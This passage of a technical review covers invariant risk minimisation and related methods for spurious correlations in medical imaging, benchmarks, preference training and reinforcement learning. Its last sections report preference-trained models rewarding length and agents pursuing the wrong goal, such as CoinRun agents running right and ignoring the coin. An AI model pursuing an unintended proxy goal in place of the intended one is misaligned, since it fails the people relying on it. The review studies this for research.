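They attribute the harm to differences in disease rates. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another, so knowing the source alone changes the odds of pneumonia by a factor of about 5.5. A network can easily identify the source. One trained to do so picked the right collection out of four 73% of the time from a patch of only 8 by 8 pixels. A network that uses this shortcut should become more accurate on sick patients from the hospital with more disease and on healthy patients from the other, and less accurate on everyone else. Accuracy changed in this way in 37 of the 47 harmful cases.

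Using the source is right if the aim is the lowest average loss at these two hospitals. Compton and colleagues note that an earlier study by Zech and colleagues found that pooling two sources improved average accuracy. But using the source makes predictions worse for patients whose diagnosis is unusual for their hospital, and for patients at any third hospital where the signature is unrelated to the diagnosis.

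IRM does not remove this shortcut. Suppose every image carries a mark identifying its hospital. A classifier that uses the mark to apply that hospital's disease rate is optimal in both environments, so it satisfies IRM's condition. It also has the lowest pooled loss. The mark never varies within a training environment, so comparing the two environments cannot show that it is unreliable. This is an extreme case of the non-overlapping environments that Kamath and colleagues warn about.

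Balancing the disease rates is a more direct remedy. Compton and colleagues removed images, usually of healthy patients, until the hospitals' rates matched. In the 47 cases where pooling had hurt performance, balancing improved on unbalanced pooling in 45, but training on the balanced pair beat training on the single hospital in only 33. In the 61 cases where pooling had already helped, balancing reduced performance in 26, probably because it discarded data.

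In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) started with 5,997 screening exams from a Canadian province, of which 149 were suspicious. They then added only abnormal cases from two other collections, so the imbalance in the added data was total. The meaning of the label changed too. In the screening data, "positive" meant suspicious enough for a recall, while in the other collections it meant a biopsied lesion, benign or malignant.

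On the screening data, AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative) fell from 0.737 to 0.644 or 0.640 with one added collection, depending on which, and to 0.620 with both. A classifier using the same image features could identify an exam's collection almost perfectly, so "not from the province" was an easy sign of disease. The makeup of the training batches may also have contributed. Each batch contained exactly 20 positives, and the added cases greatly outnumbered the roughly 100 local ones, so the network probably saw local positives much less often than before.

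Other studies find that the effect depends on which source is added. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026), training on two datasets gave an AUC on a third that was 0.034 higher than training on the worse of the two alone, and 0.048 lower than training on the better one alone. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted deaths in 12 American intensive care units and chose which hospitals to add to the training data by how hard it was to tell their patients from the target hospital's. For one hospital, adding the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Choosing similar hospitals is the opposite of seeking the widest gap, although the aim was to do well at a known hospital, not an unknown one.

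Similarity was a poorer guide to results for particular groups of patients. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) used the same database and found no significant relation between how similar the added patients were and how much accuracy changed for their ethnic group. Accuracy was lower where the share of patients predicted to die differed more from the share who died. Part of that relation is arithmetic, because a model whose predicted death rate is 10 percentage points too high must be wrong on at least 10% of patients. The relation still suggests checking outcome rates before combining data from different hospitals.

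The benefit of external data also depends on how much local data is available. For most of the intensive-care datasets in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), external data helped as much as 1,500 to 15,000 additional local patients would have. The external data added nothing once 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available.

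## Whether the benefit appears on natural data, and how environments can be built

On natural environments such as hospitals, cameras and art styles, the methods that compare environments have a poor record.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed in 2020 to compare such methods on seven image datasets, each divided into environments such as photographs and sketches. Each method trains on all the environments but one, then classifies images from the one left out, and every method gets the same amount of tuning. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) note in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that neither IRM nor any other invariance method consistently beat ERM in these tests. WILDS, a benchmark from 2021, covers shifts that arise in practice, such as those between tissue slides from different hospitals. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, its creators also found no consistent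 advantage for IRM and similar methods.

Later results have changed this picture only a little. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) tested ERM and CORAL on five of the DomainBed datasets. CORAL, which they call the suite's best single-model method, penalises differences between environments in the covariances of a network's internal features.

| Dataset | ERM, average | CORAL, average | ERM, hardest environment | CORAL, hardest environment |
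|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 78.0% | 77.9% | 64.9% | 65.0% |
| PACS | 83.4% | 85.0% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.7% | 52.3% | 53.6% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.0% | 48.5% | 34.6% | 37.2% |
| DomainNet | 31.7% | 42.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

CORAL leads by an average of 1.3 points on the first four datasets and by ten points on DomainNet. Even the DomainNet lead is not evidence about the gap between environments, because CORAL makes the features of different environments look alike without accounting for how any feature relates to the label. IRMv1 does account for this, but it scored about a point below ERM on PACS in Yoshida and Slavakis's 2025 experiments.

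### Why natural environments may show no gain

Part of the explanation may be that researchers must choose the penalty weight without seeing the test environment. They usually hold back some data from each training environment and keep the settings that score highest on it. On the original coloured digits, this procedure favours a model that follows colour over one that follows shape. It would also have favoured ERM over IRM in all nine comparisons in the main text of Grunenwald and colleagues' paper, because IRM was always less accurate on data resembling the training set.

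Holding back a whole environment to choose settings is closer to the real task, but with only two training environments, this leaves one and no gap to learn from. Choosing settings on the test environment avoids both problems by using information that a practitioner doesn't have.

In DomainBed's version of the coloured digits, each of the three environments serves as the test environment once. When the test environment is at 0.1 or 0.2, the training data include the reversed environment, so shape is the better cue and even ERM can approach 75%. Only the test at 0.9 requires a method to detect that colour is unstable. A model that fails this test scores 10% on it and averages about 53% over the three, close to the 52% that Krueger and colleagues reported for both V-REx and ERM. With settings chosen in this way, V-REx had probably lost its whole advantage.

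The problem extends to methods that look for difficult examples without environment labels. Just train twice (JTT) gives extra weight to the examples that a first network got wrong. In results collected by Pezeshki and colleagues, JTT reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group when it was tuned on validation data with group labels, and 71.2% when it was tuned without them. On CelebA, its accuracy fell from 81.1% to 48.3%, below ERM's 54.3%.

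The poor benchmark results could also come from having too few environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues derived a threshold under which IRM needs more environments than there are spurious features. PACS has four styles, one of which is held out for testing, so a method trains on three. Three environments are enough for at most two spurious features, and photographs differ from sketches in far more than two respects. If this is the main problem, better tuning will not improve the results.

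A different possibility is that natural environments differ mostly in appearance and hardly at all in the spurious relation. Two measures separate these kinds of difference. Let $z$ be a feature that is not invariant, with distributions $p$ and $q$ in two environments:

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac12\int_{S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac12\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

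The set $S$ contains the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the environments, and $T$ contains those that occur in both. The first measure, diversity shift, is large when one environment has features that the other lacks, such as pencil strokes. The second, correlation shift, is large when the same feature predicts different labels in the two environments. Both range from 0 to 1. For the two original coloured-digit training environments, diversity shift is zero because both contain red and green, and correlation shift is 0.1, which equals the gap between them.

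Estimates from trained networks, which compare training data with test data, give PACS a diversity shift of 0.81 and a correlation shift of zero. Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs, has 0.92 and zero. The coloured digits have zero and 0.55, and a version of CelebA with deliberately skewed environments has 0.02 and 0.29. If these figures are right, the standard benchmarks contain little of the correlation shift that IRM and V-REx rely on. Comparing environments cannot teach a model that pencil strokes are an unreliable cue if only one environment contains them.

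These estimates are rough, though. The exact correlation shift between the pooled coloured training data and the test data is 0.75, whereas the estimate is 0.55. The networks used for the estimates also learn features that distinguish the two environments. When styles are very different, hardly any feature values occur in both environments, which leaves almost no data on which to measure a correlation shift. An estimate of zero on PACS is therefore weak evidence that no spurious relation changes there.

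### Environments built around a known bias

Researchers can build environments that vary in the right respect when natural ones do not. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, tried this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The standard datasets for this task contain well-known shortcuts: negation words in the hypothesis tend to occur with contradiction, and a large overlap in wording between the two sentences with entailment.

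They began with an artificial shortcut, a marker at the start of the hypothesis that agreed with the label in 70% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. They trained all of BERT, a pretrained language model, on about 549,000 sentence pairs. When the marker was always wrong, ERM scored 79.2%, IRM 83.5%, and a model trained without markers 88.9%. ERM scored only about ten points below the model trained without markers because the sentences predicted the label better than the marker did. Without markers, the model was right about 90% of the time, while the marker agreed with the label in 80% of the pooled training data.

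For the natural shortcuts, they had to find out which examples fit the bias. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Train a biased model that sees only the suspect feature, for instance the hypothesis without its premise.
2. Set aside as unbiased the examples on which this model has almost no preference between labels.
3. Sort the others by whether the biased model's prediction matches the label, and drop those where its two leading labels are close.
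4. Draw from the matching and mismatching examples to build one environment with 70% agreement and another with 90%, then fill each up with unbiased examples.

To keep memorisation out of the sorting, the biased model never scored an example it had trained on.

With the hypothesis-only shortcut, IRM raised accuracy on mismatching test examples from 62.6% to 65.1% but lowered it on matching ones from 97.4% to 91.4%. With the word-overlap shortcut, IRM raised the class-averaged score on mismatching examples from 62.7 to 64.1, but its results varied by 3.9 points between runs. The gap between training environments was 0.2 for both shortcuts, the same as in the text experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues, where IRM gained up to 58 points.

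The gains may be small partly because the two environments also differed in how reliable their labels were. In the test data, annotators split three to two on the label for 31% of the mismatching examples, compared with 11% of the matching ones. If the training data are similar, about 17% of the biased examples in the 70% environment have such doubtful labels, compared with about 13% in the 90% environment. Sorting examples by a natural shortcut therefore changes the relation the model should learn as well as the spurious one, though the difference here is small.

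Dranker and colleagues then varied other properties of the training data while keeping the gap at 0.2. A stronger shortcut hurt ERM more than IRM. IRM improved as more of the examples contained the shortcut. With the natural shortcuts and smaller datasets, ERM did better, and some IRM runs collapsed to near-random predictions. Other researchers had written two challenge sets to expose these shortcuts. IRM was no better than ERM on one and worse on the other.

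This study reports no test that used text genres as environments, although Grunenwald and colleagues also credit it with one. A better comparison is *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021), which treats the body of a language model as the representation and the layers that predict words as the classifier, and trains them on text from several sources. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, the method's benefits were clearer when the experimenters set out to remove a particular bias than across broad collections of text.

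After testing inserted words, Grunenwald and colleagues tested a correlation that exists in the world, between gender and profession. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and resampled the biographies so that 99% of people in one environment and 80% in the other had the gender typical of their profession. In the test data, everyone had the gender less typical of their profession. Across ten pairs of professions, mean accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM.

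The gain was larger, 44 points against 27, for the five pairs whose biographies read most alike. In the extreme case, attorneys and paralegals, ERM classified 8.4% of biographies correctly and IRM 47.1%, which is still worse than chance. With disc jockeys and paralegals, ERM already scored 74.9%, and IRM's lead of 6.6 points was smaller than the variation between runs. In a test with six professions, ERM reached 70.6% even though gender was completely misleading, but this was a single run.

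These figures are the best evidence that IRM can remove a natural correlation, but the difference between the environments and the label noise are both still artificial. Grunenwald and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels to make gender competitive with the text, and the effect depends on whether they did this before or after resampling. If they resampled first, as their description suggests, gender agrees with the noisy labels 74.5% and 65% of the time, so the gap is about 0.1 rather than 0.19. If they flipped the labels first, the gap stays at 0.19 and gender predicts the labels much better than a perfect reading of the text would.

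Another experiment, ActorCorr, used a shortcut that carries meaning of its own. It replaced an actor's name in 5% of a set of film reviews, using Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. The name agreed with the review's verdict every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The test used three versions of each review: unchanged, with the agreeing name, and with the misleading name.

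| Method | Unchanged | Agreeing name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, penalty weight 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

The names affected IRM much less, but its accuracy over the three conditions together was 70.4%, against ERM's 73.9%. With a weaker penalty, weighted at 10, IRM reached 74.5% but still relied on the names almost as much. Under the stronger penalty, putting Freeman into negative reviews still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, but putting Sandler into positive reviews raised it by 5.1. The model had started to use the Sandler cue backwards, and averaging over the two classes hides this by making the names appear to have little effect.

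### Dividing a dataset to widen the gap

Resampling requires someone to know the spurious feature. Several methods try to find good environments in a pooled dataset without that knowledge, and *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* gives two conditions for a good division, which come from the 2022 work of Lin and colleagues on a method called ZIN. Let $X_{\text{inv}}$ be the invariant features, $X_{\text{sp}}$ the spurious ones, $E$ the environment and $H$ the conditional entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the label $Y$:

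$$H(Y\mid X_{\text{inv}}) = H(Y\mid X_{\text{inv}},E), \qquad H(Y\mid X_{\text{sp}}) - H(Y\mid X_{\text{sp}},E) > 0$$

To someone who knows the invariant features, the environment reveals nothing more about the label. To someone who knows only the spurious features, it reveals something. The difference on the right grows with the gap, as one can see by dividing the same pooled coloured digits, 15% of which have a misleading colour, in several ways:

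| Division | Flip probabilities | Uncertainty removed by knowing the environment | Mean flip probability, environments weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random halves | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| The original environments | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.010 nats | 0.15 |
| All misleading images in one half | 0 and 0.30 | 0.117 nats | 0.15 |
| Misleading images in an environment of their own | 0 and 1 | 0.423 nats | 0.50 |

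The last division has the widest possible gap, but it also lowers the average strength of the colour correlation. Its two environments contain 85% and 15% of the images, and IRM's objective weights each environment's average loss equally. After this reweighting, colour predicts the label correctly exactly half the time, so even a method that ignored the environment labels would gain nothing from using colour. When a method discovers such a division and then generalises well, the lower average strength may fully explain the result.

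Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), the method of Creager and colleagues, aims for exactly this division:

1. Train a reference model by ERM and freeze it.
2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments, and adjust these probabilities until the reference model's IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the inferred environments, with IRM or Group DRO.

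"Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" proves that, for a reference model that uses only the spurious feature, no split violates invariance more than separating the examples where that feature agrees with the label from those where it doesn't. On the coloured digits, where ERM relies on colour, EIIL scored 68.4% in the reversed environment without seeing any environment labels. IRM scored 65.5% with the original environment labels, and ERM scored 13.8%. The difference between EIIL and IRM is within the variation between runs.

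The method depends on the reference model relying on colour rather than shape. If ERM has learned shape, the second step puts images whose shape matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. The third step then discards shape because its relationship to the label reverses between the environments. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the label noise. Above 20% noise, EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, where ERM learns shape, EIIL failed and ERM did well. A hand-coded colour classifier worked as the reference model at every noise level.

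On Waterbirds, EIIL followed by Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for Group DRO with the true groups. EIIL worked better when Creager and colleagues stopped training the reference model early, presumably because networks learn backgrounds before birds. On the WILDS task of recognising abuse in a large collection of online comments, worst-group accuracy was 61.6% for ERM, 67.0% for EIIL and 69.8% for Group DRO with the true groups.

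EDNIL, the method with the multi-head network, is meant to work without a biased reference model. Each head represents an environment, and each example joins the environment whose head predicts it best, so the heads come to specialise in different spurious relations. Training alternates between this network and an IRM model that learns from the current division. An extra loss term keeps the network from simply sorting the examples by label. On census data where the link between income and a person's race and sex reversed in the test set, ERM scored 40.7%, EIIL 70.2% and EDNIL 77.5%. Without the extra term, EDNIL fell to 41.3%.

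### Learning from held-out mistakes

Cross-risk minimisation (XRM), from Pezeshki and colleagues, addresses two weaknesses of EIIL. A reference model that has memorised the exceptions no longer reveals them, and deciding when to stop its training normally takes validation data with group labels. XRM relies on held-out predictions, as the memorisation-aware training of Bayat and colleagues does, and proceeds as follows:

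1. Divide the training data at random into halves and train one of two "twin" networks on each half.
2. During training, let each twin predict the examples it is not learning from. Where such a prediction contradicts the label, replace the label, with a probability that rises with the twin's confidence, by the predicted one.
3. Try several settings for the twins and keep the pair that ends with the most changed labels.
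4. Put every example that either twin misclassifies, judged by its original label, in one environment and all the others in the second.

If there are $n$ classes and a twin gives its preferred class a probability of $p$, the chance of replacing the label is

$$\Big(p-\frac1n\Big)\frac{n}{n-1}$$

With two classes, the probability of replacing a label is zero at a confidence of 50%, one half at 75%, and one at 100%. The replacements are meant to make the twins worse classifiers. After each one, the other twin trains on a label that confirms the shortcut, so both twins come to classify by background and misclassify nearly all the birds that appear against the wrong background. Pezeshki and colleagues then treat each combination of label and inferred environment as a group and train a new network with Group DRO.

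These are the Waterbirds results they report:

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | no | 66.4% |
| EIIL | no | no | 64.5% |
| EIIL | no | yes | 78.7% |
| XRM, then Group DRO | no | no | 88.1% |
| Group DRO | yes | yes | 86.5% |

Without group labels for tuning, EIIL is no better than ERM, whereas XRM does about as well as human annotation. Group DRO's worst-group score, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, was 80.4% with XRM's groups and 80.5% with human labels. XRM's groups were less reliable with other training methods. A method that discards data until all groups are the same size scored 71.1% on the online comments with human groups but 44.6% with XRM's.

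XRM's success provides little evidence about the gap between sources of data, since XRM needs only one source. It does show that a network's own errors can often be used to find the misleading examples, after which Group DRO can prevent the new network from neglecting them. Waterbirds is also a constructed dataset, made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, and its single dominant shortcut suits this approach. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs that was not designed around a shortcut. On it, the twins mostly classified planes in blue skies and deer on green land correctly and got less typical pictures wrong.

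### Environments made by transforming the data

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) creates new environments instead of dividing existing data. The method starts with a chosen family of transformations, such as recolouring digits with a given flip probability or rotating them by a given angle. It then learns a distribution over the family, alternating between updating the model and updating the distribution. It can use the penalty of IRM, V-REx or CORAL, or the objective of Group DRO. A further term keeps the distribution close to a fixed starting distribution.

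On the coloured digits, their adaptive version of IRM scored 72.3% in the reversed environment, compared with 66.8% for IRM with the original environments. It settled on flip probabilities around 0.35. Matymov and colleagues explain that correlations of this strength are easy to learn from and still expose colour as unstable. A simpler explanation is that at a mean flip probability of 0.35 shape is the better cue even for ERM. The variants they tested fit this explanation:

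| Version of the method | Mean flip probability | Reversed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Without the term that limits the distribution | 0.198 | 67.5% |
| With a simpler distribution | 0.287 | 68.9% |
| With a fixed variance | 0.312 | 69.5% |
| Complete | 0.354 | 72.3% |

Accuracy rises with the mean flip probability in every row. Ordinary IRM scored 72.2% with hand-picked environments at flip probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, where colour is useless on average.

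The objective is also puzzling, because Matymov and colleagues write that the learned distribution maximises the IRM penalty, but their formula minimises loss and penalty over both the distribution and the model. Minimising over the distribution favours easy environments in which colour predicts the label well. The result in the first row, where only the limiting term is missing, shifts in that direction.

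On rotated digits, the adaptive method scored 94.2% in the worst case and IRM scored 65.8%, but IRM was trained at 0 and 90 degrees, while the adaptive method was trained across all the angles in the test. On Waterbirds, the adaptive version of Group DRO matched the ordinary version at 78.0% with a small network. With a larger network it reached 87.8%, compared with a published figure of 86.0%. Users still have to supply the transformations, and for the coloured digits they must know that colour is the problem.

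### What pooled data cannot reveal

All these methods need some assumption about which features are spurious. Lin and colleagues proved in the ZIN work that, in general, no method can learn the invariant features from pooled data alone. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of digit datasets that are identical when pooled. In one dataset of each pair, colour's reliability changes between environments and shape's stays fixed. In the other, colour is the stable cue. The test data reverse the unstable cue's correlation with the label.

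| Accuracy on pooled data | Stable cue | ERM | XRM, then Group DRO | Stable cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | colour | 75% | 40% | 75% |

XRM performs better than ERM when shape is the stable feature and worse when colour is, but a user cannot tell from the pooled data which case applies. XRM assumes that the feature a network learns fastest is the spurious one. This is often true of backgrounds and textures, but a simple feature can also be the right one. EIIL assumes that its reference model has learned the spurious feature, whether or not that feature is easy to learn. ZIN requires additional information about each example, such as where or when it was recorded, and the user has to choose information that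 meets the two conditions on a good division.

Genuine environment labels are valuable for the same reason. In each pair above, knowing which environment each image came from would immediately show which cue varies. Inferred environments can widen the gap in a suspect feature, but the reason to distrust that feature has to come from elsewhere.

### Measuring the gap before choosing a method

A practitioner who has environment labels and a suspect feature can estimate the gap using the biased model of Dranker and colleagues. This involves training a model that sees only the suspect feature, for example the background with the animal cut out, and measuring its accuracy on held-out data from each environment. The range of these accuracies estimates the gap, and their mean estimates the average strength. With 1,000 held-out examples per environment and accuracies near 80%, the difference between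 two environments has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so an apparent gap of less than five points could easily be chance.

The suspect feature's accuracy can be compared with that of a second model trained on everything else. If the second model is clearly more accurate on the pooled data, ERM may be enough, provided the network doesn't memorise the exceptions. If the suspect feature is the better predictor and its accuracy varies between environments, IRM or V-REx can use that variation. If the suspect feature is the better predictor and equally accurate in every environment, these penalties can't help, and the remaining options are to collect different data or label the groups for Group DRO.

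When nobody has a particular feature in mind, one can test the predictions of an ordinary ERM model instead. The test is based on Creager and colleagues' condition that examples with the same prediction should have the same average label in every environment. One groups held-back examples into bands by predicted probability and compares the share of positive labels in each band across environments. On the original coloured digits, a model that follows colour might give all red images an 85% chance of a positive label, while the true share would be 90% in one environment and 80% in the other. Repeating the comparison with shuffled environment labels shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. This check is stricter than the IRMv1 penalty, which can miss errors that cancel between bands, and more direct than the median range of correlations that Zhou and colleagues propose.

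A measured difference can also come from unequal label noise or class proportions. Resampling rules out unequal class proportions, and having several people relabel a small sample from each environment would reveal unequal noise. Repeating the comparison for each class also helps, because opposite effects can cancel in an average, as they did with the actors' names.

Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because the comparison cannot reveal a shortcut that is equally strong at every source. For example, all the hospitals might lay a ruler beside suspicious moles.

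## Whether the argument carries over to preference training and reinforcement learning

Language models trained on people's choices between responses can pick up spurious features, and so can game-playing agents trained on rewards. If better responses tend to be longer, a model may learn to write longer responses, and an agent that always finds its reward in one corner may learn to go to that corner.

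Ordinary preference training and reinforcement learning also optimise an average, so the earlier result about pooled data still applies. If the sources of data differ only in how often the spurious feature conflicts with the intended goal, widening the gap between them without changing the average rate of conflict can't help, though raising that average might.

### Pairs of equally good responses

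Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses in which annotators have marked the better one. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse it with a linear model. Some features of a response determine its quality, and others, such as length, only correlate with it. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the difference in features between winner and loser, and $w$ the change in the model's feature weights during training. The loss on a pair is

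$$-\log\sigma(\beta\, w^\top\Delta\phi)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The quantity $\beta\,w^\top\Delta\phi$ is the margin by which training has made the model favour the winner. If margins are small, the best weights satisfy $\Sigma w = (2/\beta)\,\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average of $\Delta\phi$ and $\Sigma$ the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$. A spurious feature can therefore gain weight because winners have more of it on average, or because it correlates with quality.

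Moya and colleagues conclude that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, even with unlimited data. However, if annotators' choices follow the logistic curve that the loss assumes, and depend only on quality features that the model can see, the spurious weight that minimises the full loss is exactly zero, however strongly length correlates with quality. The weight usually stays nonzero only if length carries information about the choice that the visible quality features lack. Colour carries such information in the digits because it reflects the label noise.

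Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and picks the "winner" of each pair at random. Suppose that the model favours the longer of two equally good responses by a margin of 2. If the random label picks the longer response, the gradient raises the margin with a strength of 0.12. If it picks the shorter one, the gradient lowers the margin with a strength of 0.88. On average, the gradient lowers the margin with a strength of 0.38. The two effects cancel at a margin of zero, so training on ties alone would bring the spurious weight to zero. Ties do not directly change the quality weights, because quality does not differ within a pair.

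The ordinary pairs still push the spurious weight up, so it settles above zero. Let $t$ be the share of ties in the training set, and $\kappa$ the variance of the spurious differences in ties relative to ordinary pairs. If the spurious features vary equally in every direction, the fraction of the spurious weight that remains is at most

$$\frac{1-t}{(1-t)+t\,\kappa}$$

| Share of ties | Weight remaining, $\kappa=1$ | Weight remaining, $\kappa=5$ |
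|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 64% |
| 30% | 70% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |

A few ties therefore help much more if their responses differ strongly in the spurious features.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model that had to choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating helped determine quality. Other attributes, such as building age and lobby size, had no effect on quality but had a correlation of 0.99 with it in training. After training on 5,000 ordinary pairs, the model chose correctly in 64.1% of test pairs where this correlation was reversed. Accuracy rose to 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the training set (about 560 pairs), and to 86.4% with equal numbers of ties and ordinary pairs.

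A separate comparison used 30% ties of two kinds. In the first, the irrelevant attributes still followed quality, so they differed little between the two hotels. In the second, one hotel had the best irrelevant attributes and the other had the worst.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
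| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Low-contrast ties produced more than half of the gain on reversed data and nearly all of the gain on data without the correlation. Some of this may come from the roughly 2,100 extra training examples, since no model in the comparison was trained on that many extra ordinary pairs. However, in an experiment with a smaller neural network, accuracy on reversed data stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 ordinary pairs. Making a quarter of the pairs ties raised it to about 70%.

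### Does tie training only weaken the correlation?

One objection, which is correct, is that tie training only weakens the average spurious correlation in the dataset. If the irrelevant attributes favoured the winner in every ordinary pair, they would favour it in 95% of pairs in a training set with 10% ties and in 75% of pairs in one with 50% ties. DPO pools ties with ordinary pairs and does not use environment labels.

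Training on tied pairs with random preference labels can be a practical way to weaken a spurious correlation. The usual alternative is to find pairs where the better response scores worse on the spurious feature, which requires knowing the feature. Identifying a tie only requires judging that two responses are equally good. Random labels then weaken the correlation between preference and every feature in which the responses differ, including features nobody has thought of.

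That judgement is also the main weakness. If annotators rate a persuasive wrong answer as equal to a correct one, labelling the pair at random reduces the weight on correctness. In a linear test by Moya and colleagues, small random differences in quality within pairs did little harm, but their variance was only a fiftieth of the variance of the spurious differences. The problem would be more serious if annotators consistently missed the same kind of error.

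*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) raises another limitation, which is that random labels leave the bias in the ordinary pairs unchanged. Its method labels the extra pairs in one chosen direction, calibrated to cancel that bias. This can remove the average bias completely, but only if the calibration is right. A spurious feature can still gain weight through its correlation with quality.

Some ties are also much more useful than others. In a later paper, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out that a tie changes nothing if the model is already indifferent between the two responses. They trained a model on ordinary pairs, measured its margin on each candidate tie, and kept the ties with the largest margins in either direction. On a new version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy on reversed data, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. On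 a second task, where the safer response usually contained more emojis in training, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. In their linear experiments, some ties increased reliance on the spurious features, so adding varied data does not always help.

### When two features always agree

If a spurious feature and the intended one agree in every training example, the data cannot determine which one the model learns. For example, fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to separate Spanish code from English prose produces a classifier that sorts by language, even when tested on English code and Spanish prose.

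Experiments of this kind with 37 text features gave each feature a "feature strength" score, similar to a chess rating. The difference between two scores predicts which feature a fine-tuned classifier will follow, and this prediction was correct in 92% of held-out pairings. Language had one of the highest scores, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy had some of the lowest. A classifier meant to detect lying could therefore easily learn some other property that its examples of lying share. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned classifier towards it. Because the features always agreed in training, there was no gap between environments to exploit, and environment labels would not have helped. The experiments also do not show how many conflicting examples it would take to make a classifier follow the weaker feature.

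Reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. But this preference for colour may not be stable. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports on more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. The agents learned to detect the goal through one colour channel, and retraining with a different random seed could change which cue they preferred.

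### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues use "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Their main example is CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent only for reaching a coin. They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

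An agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway, so the share of coins collected can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same training collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 randomised levels. This was only 3.63 percentage points above the baseline, so the agent probably collected most of those coins by accident.

Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Randomising the coin's position in 2% of levels reduced goal misgeneralisation to roughly a third of its original rate, and larger shares reduced it further. This experiment varied how reliably going right led to reward on average, and training used no environment labels.

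The 2% figure is surprisingly low. If an agent that runs right and ignores the coin still hits it in about 55% of randomised levels, it misses the reward in less than 1% of all training levels. In the original coloured digits, ERM still followed colour even though colour had an error rate of 15%. The results probably differ because the coin always gives the reward, whereas label noise makes a digit's shape unreliable. ERM also did well on the digits once Choe and colleagues removed that noise, so a small share of examples where the shortcut fails may be enough when the intended feature is always reliable.

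The kind of variation also matters. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found slower progress in a maze where they placed the reward, a piece of cheese, at random within a region around the upper right corner. They gradually enlarged the region, and agents kept using location as a guide until it was quite large. This may be because an agent that heads for the corner and searches nearby loses little reward while the region is small. Both experiments made location a less reliable guide on average, again without environment labels.

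### Selecting levels by regret

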